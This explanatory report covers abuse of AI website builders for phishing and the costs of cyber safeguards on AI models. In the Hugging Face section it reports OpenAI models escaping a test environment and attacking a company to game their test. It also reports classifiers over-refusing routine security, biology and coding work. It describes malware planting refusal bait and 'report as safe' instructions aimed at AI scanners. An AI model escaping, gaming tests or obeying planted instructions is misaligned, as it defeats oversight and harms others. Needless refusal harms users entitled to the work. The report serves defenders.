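Publication is the natural point for the strictest check, because a draft that only its author can open harms nobody else unless the author exports it. Guardio, which had given Lovable the lowest score in its test, now scans every site created on Lovable for phishing, scams and impersonation so that malicious sites can be removed before anyone visits them. However, Guardio now has a commercial interest in Lovable looking safe, and its announcement gives no detection or false-positive rate.

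Lovable (2026) also announced an automatic scan before publication, but that one looks for security flaws in the user's own app, not for fraud.

The builder should check a page at publication and again after any edit that affects the brand, the form, the links or the web address, because a user can publish a harmless page and change it later. Regular scans are also necessary because a page may load material from another site, and that material can change without any edit in the builder. If a page turns harmful at a random moment, a daily scan reaches it after 12 hours on average and 24 at worst, so busy new pages need more frequent scans.

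These checks do not cover code that users export and host elsewhere. Okta also found copies of the v0 tool on GitHub that Vercel does not control.

A false alarm at this stage can delay an honest business's launch or take its working shop offline. The builder can reduce the damage by leaving the last approved version online while someone reviews the edit. If the new evidence suggests that the approved version was also fraudulent, the builder should take it offline.

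### Handling abuse reports

Outsiders reported more than half of the phishing cases that Vercel acted on, so a website builder needs a working reporting channel. On its *Phishing/Fraud Report* page, Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and to prioritize active phishing. A company that reports an impersonation of its brand has to supply its official web address and proof that it owns the brand.

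Reports can still go unanswered. Someone from the hosting company Cloud86 wrote on Vercel's public forum that a copy of its customer login page remained online after several reports. The security company Group-IB posted a similar complaint there about a page selling fraudulent football tickets. Two complaints don't show how common such delays are, but a builder could show how quickly it acts by publishing the median time from first report to removal.

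For the first half of 2025, Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* lists 131,405 reports of phishing on sites the company hosted. Cloudflare acted on 40,596 of them, or about 31%. When it didn't act, this was often because the report was incomplete or invalid, or because it had already dealt with the page. The company took another 82,498 actions on its own initiative, so a website builder that relied only on reports would miss much of the phishing on its sites.

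A website builder should not automatically remove every reported page, because a competitor can file a false report. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, describes continued misuse of the copyright takedown system and says that people increasingly use AI to exploit such tools. A reviewer should open the page and check the evidence before acting. If the page is collecting bank passwords, the builder can disable the form at once and finish the review afterwards.

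### Taking pages down

Taking a page down protects later visitors but does not recover passwords that earlier visitors entered. If the builder also hosts the database, it can preserve the records and tell the bank which customers to protect. It should also search for other pages that send form data to the same destination, because DeHarty found that attackers can easily redeploy a page after a takedown. Restricting attackers' accounts can slow them down.

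If the page came from a public project, the builder should stop new copies and check existing ones individually, because deleting them all could remove honest sites that started from the same layout. Blocking a builder's whole shared domain would also block honest sites, although Proofpoint suggests that organisations consider allowing only approved uses of frequently abused tools.

A designer whose site disappears needs to know which feature caused the removal and how to appeal. Cloudflare received only 166 counter-notices and appeals about phishing in that half-year, about one for every 740 actions. This may mean it made few mistakes, but some owners may have moved their sites elsewhere instead of appealing.

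### A page that resembles a bank's login

Suppose a user builds a page with the name and colours of Harbour Bank, an invented bank, and boxes for a customer number and password. The user says the bank has hired them to redesign its website. The request is ordinary, so the builder creates a private draft. Before publication, the page check finds both the imitation and the password box, and the case goes to a reviewer, who looks for these facts:

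| Question | Evidence for clearing the page | Evidence for condemning it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the form send passwords? | Nowhere, or to the bank's own login system | To a private account or an unrelated server |
| Where will the page appear? | On a domain that the bank already uses | On a new domain that imitates the bank's name |
| Who confirms the contract? | The bank, through contact details on its official site | Only the user, or a person the user put forward |
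| What else is in the project? | Other screens of the redesign, with invented customers | Login pages for several unrelated banks |

Suppose the form sends nothing, the user wants to use the builder's free web address, and the bank has not yet replied. These facts don't show whether the page is fraudulent. The reviewer can let the designer share a labelled preview with named people if the password box is disabled, but should not allow a public page yet. This lets an honest designer keep working without giving a thief a working phishing page on the builder's site.

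The reviewer can approve the page if the bank confirms the contract and connects the page to its own domain. Proof that the user controls a domain with a similar name would not be enough, because a thief can buy one.

If the form instead sends passwords to the user's private messaging account, the reviewer should block the page, preserve the evidence and warn the bank. Even a genuine contract would not justify sending customers' passwords to that account. If the account first appears as the destination in an edit made after approval, the builder should hold the edit, keep the approved page online if it is still safe, and ask the bank whether it knew about the change.

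## What blocking costs legitimate developers, and access for verified users

A legitimate designer may lose a day waiting for a reviewer to check a bank page. Security professionals can lose much more, because they handle attack code, stolen passwords and unfixed flaws every day, and cyber classifiers look for that material. An over-refusal rate averaged across all users doesn't show how much blocking affects this group.

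### Who runs into the blocks

Incident responders noticed the problem soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The security magazine CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had tried the model on routine incident response, detection and forensic work. The safeguards passed these tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If broader testing gives the same result, the classifiers may be reacting to any security topic rather than to signs of malice.

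Malware analysts have had similar trouble. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code how the install script of a malicious software package stole login tokens. Claude Code refused, although the malware targeted Claude Code itself. The request was dual-use, because the answer would help a defender find infected computers and also help someone build a copy of the malware.

Developers can hit the same limits while fixing their own products. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer had also hit blocks while checking whether published attack code would work against the service, which a classifier can misclassify as preparing an attack.

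Safeguards have blocked teachers and students working on biology. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it listed learning about biology among the uses that would trigger them far less often. Computer security teachers need realistic examples of attacks, so the cyber classifiers probably interrupt some of their lessons too.

### How often the safeguards interrupt work

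When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers found much higher rates in the subjects the classifiers cover. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
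| Anthropic | All users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cyber security questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, the average across all sessions would still be under 5%.

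Blocking can sharply lower a model's score on one set of questions while barely changing its average. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score was 75.14% the first way and 74.92% the second. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

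The effect of blocking also depended on how people reached the model. Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the programming interface refused them unless the developer had turned on the fallback. If a company built a coding tool on Fable 5 and missed that setting, its customers got no answer to flagged requests that would have been passed to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

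Interruptions became more common before they declined. In July, Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with a stricter classifier, trained after the Amazon researchers' bypass. According to the blog rentierdigital, a benchmark project called BridgeMind reran its coding tests the next day, and nine of its 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored those nine tasks as zero, so Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. A real user would have received Opus 4.8's work, and 12 tasks are too few to estimate the rate of interruptions precisely. But the tasks came from a general coding test, so the result suggests that the new classifier interfered with everyday programming.

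Later releases loosened the limits. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it permits work on vulnerabilities in source code. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. The August update made biology fallbacks much rarer, but Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

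Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly, writing on the software company Waxell's blog, treats this figure as a 60% drop in false positives, but an intervention can also be a correct block, so the two numbers may differ. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. The ./techtipsy post dates from November, so developers were still running into blocks after these changes.

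### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, over-refusal hindered the response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset and collected credentials for the company's internal systems. AI agents carried out the whole attack and left a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial language models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

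The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. With its help, they did in hours what would normally take days. Because they ran the model on their own hardware, the attack data, including the credentials it contained, never left the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the attack, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack turned out to have come from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI reports that they escaped an isolated environment while it was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. They were searching for information that would help them pass the test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but it doesn't show that criminals have better access to AI than defenders do.

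Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to vet, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves. Defenders can also apply for verified access in advance. Even a two-day review would have been too slow in this case, because the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

### Text planted to trigger refusals

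Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious files. Some attackers now try to provoke refusals, because a model that refuses partway through a file may never reach the dangerous part.

The security company ESET found an example in a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that was attacking a target in Ukraine. The script contained an unrelated request that models normally refuse, written as a comment, which has no effect when the program runs. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (WeLiveSecurity, 2026) explains that the aim was to make an AI scanner stop before it read the malicious code. Other researchers have found similar text in malicious packages on public software registries. Some packages instead contained instructions to report them as safe, or filler meant to overwhelm the scanner.

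The script suggests that the group expected its target to use an AI scanner, but it doesn't show that the text ever fooled one. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, recommends combining AI analysis with other layers, such as running the file in an isolated environment, watching its behaviour, checking its reputation and having experts examine it. He adds that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

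A scanner should also never record a refusal as a clean result. If the model declines to read a file, the system can hold it and send it to a different check. The system can also treat the refusal as a warning sign, because a request for weapons instructions does not belong in an ordinary business script. The same applies to a coding tool that uses a language model to scan users' files.

### Fallback and partial help

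Passing a request to a weaker model gives the user an answer while withholding the stronger model's most dangerous skills. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for a small fix that either model could make, but the switch can worsen results on long jobs. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The flagged tasks may also have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

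Fallback helps less when the older model also has safeguards. The ./techtipsy engineer complained that the older model also resisted the work. A provider can't simply remove those safeguards, because an older model can easily fulfill some harmful requests.

Users also need to know when a switch happens, or they may blame their own instructions for a worse result. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had produced it. Anthropic had also hidden the Fable 5 safeguards that limited help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company apologised and decided to make them visible, according to Fortune (2026).

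A model could have given AppSec Santa partial help by explaining how to remove the malicious package and which passwords to replace, without describing the theft in enough detail to copy it. The main model has to decide what to leave out, because a classifier that blocks or reroutes whole requests cannot answer part of one. But an analyst writing a detection rule may need the omitted details.

### What verified users can do

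OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer verified access widely. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Only about 40 organisations were then getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers in October. The table summarises both companies' published terms.

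| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
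| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the work they permit, and even an individual with Defense Access can use Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's tiers also differ in the models they cover. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so an independent researcher must choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and looser limits.

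Neither company intends to require approval for everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. The ./techtipsy engineer's experience suggests that the classifiers sometimes block such work anyway.

To apply to Anthropic, an individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it protects its accounts, for example by replacing access keys every seven days. Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must document its organisation's security programme, provide evidence of its own skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without an established credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews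 every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and verify their identity, which includes a government ID check according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must register a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the right person is present. The key makes the account harder to steal, though it doesn't reveal the user's intentions. Criminals already steal access to AI models, and an account with looser safeguards is worth more to them.

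Approval removes only some of the blocks. At every tier, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference. Its biology safeguards also stay in place. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that approved users may still get refusals during permitted work. OpenAI's looser setting is off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn it on will see no change.

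A company that builds a coding tool can't pass its own approval on to its customers. OpenAI prohibits this for Daybreak. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the applicant's own staff operate the model, and for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts, which excludes most coding tools.

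If a Claude-based coding tool supports Anthropic's programme, its users can apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves through an enrolment link. The tool's maker can therefore offer approved security professionals looser safeguards without reviewing their identity documents itself.

### Delay, identity papers and stored data

Anthropic has shortened some of its application reviews, from a target of seven business days in October to a later target of two days for Defense Access. Red Team Access has a two-week target, but high demand is making reviews take longer. A security team can apply before it needs access, but an ordinary developer may not know that approval is necessary until a classifier interrupts an urgent fix.

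The ./techtipsy engineer also objected to handing over identity papers, which might leak, to protect a service the engineer already controlled. A provider could instead check that a developer controls a website or code repository, but this would not identify who is responsible if someone misuses the access. Identity checks are therefore easier to justify for exploit development than for a one-line repair.

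Checks can also exclude legitimate users. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its process, and they had to apply again. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It may therefore turn away honest defenders because of where or for whom they work.

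Data retention is a separate concern that affects more than verified users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep all traffic on models of that capability for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning tests secret, declined to run them on Fable 5 under those terms. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the consultancy Forrester, warns that governments could also see records kept for safety.

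Anthropic replies that it needs the records to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time a person reads it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep it when they use the verification programme for internal work, so the ./techtipsy engineer's claim that applicants give up any exemption is not quite right. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Neither option is likely to help a developer working alone.

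### Whether open-weight models make safeguards pointless

Critics argue that strict safeguards mainly burden honest users, because criminals can turn to open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said that open-weight models were becoming almost as good as the leading ones. The ./techtipsy engineer switched to an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, and used it to confirm the flaw and help fix it.

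The number of models is weak evidence, because many may be variants of a few originals, and a model that never refuses may still be bad at hacking. A test by Anthropic is stronger evidence for the critics, because the models that matched Fable 5's results in the Amazon case included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 therefore withheld little from an attacker.

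OpenAI's reply, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, concerns more advanced skills. It describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before the most dangerous abilities become widely available. Safeguards can extend that time even if they can't prevent the spread forever. If defenders fix a flaw during the window, attackers can't use a later open-weight model to exploit it.

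The two positions differ mostly over what an attacker could get elsewhere. Suppose a classifier blocks 500 requests, ten of them from attackers. If eight of the ten can get equally good help from an open-weight model, the blocks hinder two attackers and interrupt 490 honest users. If no open-weight model can do the work, the same blocks hinder all ten. As open-weight models improve, blocking hinders fewer attackers but interrupts just as many honest users, unless the developer narrows the classifier.

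Evidence from real attacks is mixed. Anthropic's account bans and the Cisco Talos logs show that many attackers still use commercial coding tools, perhaps for their quality or only for convenience. But one user Talos studied switched to an uncensored model because of repeated refusals.

The objection is therefore strongest for dual-use requests that open-weight models already handle well. Model developers could test the best of those models on the categories they block, and allow requests where an answer would no longer give an attacker anything new. For openly malicious requests, such as building ransomware to extort a hospital, honest users lose almost nothing when a tool refuses, so even a small obstacle to attackers is worth having.
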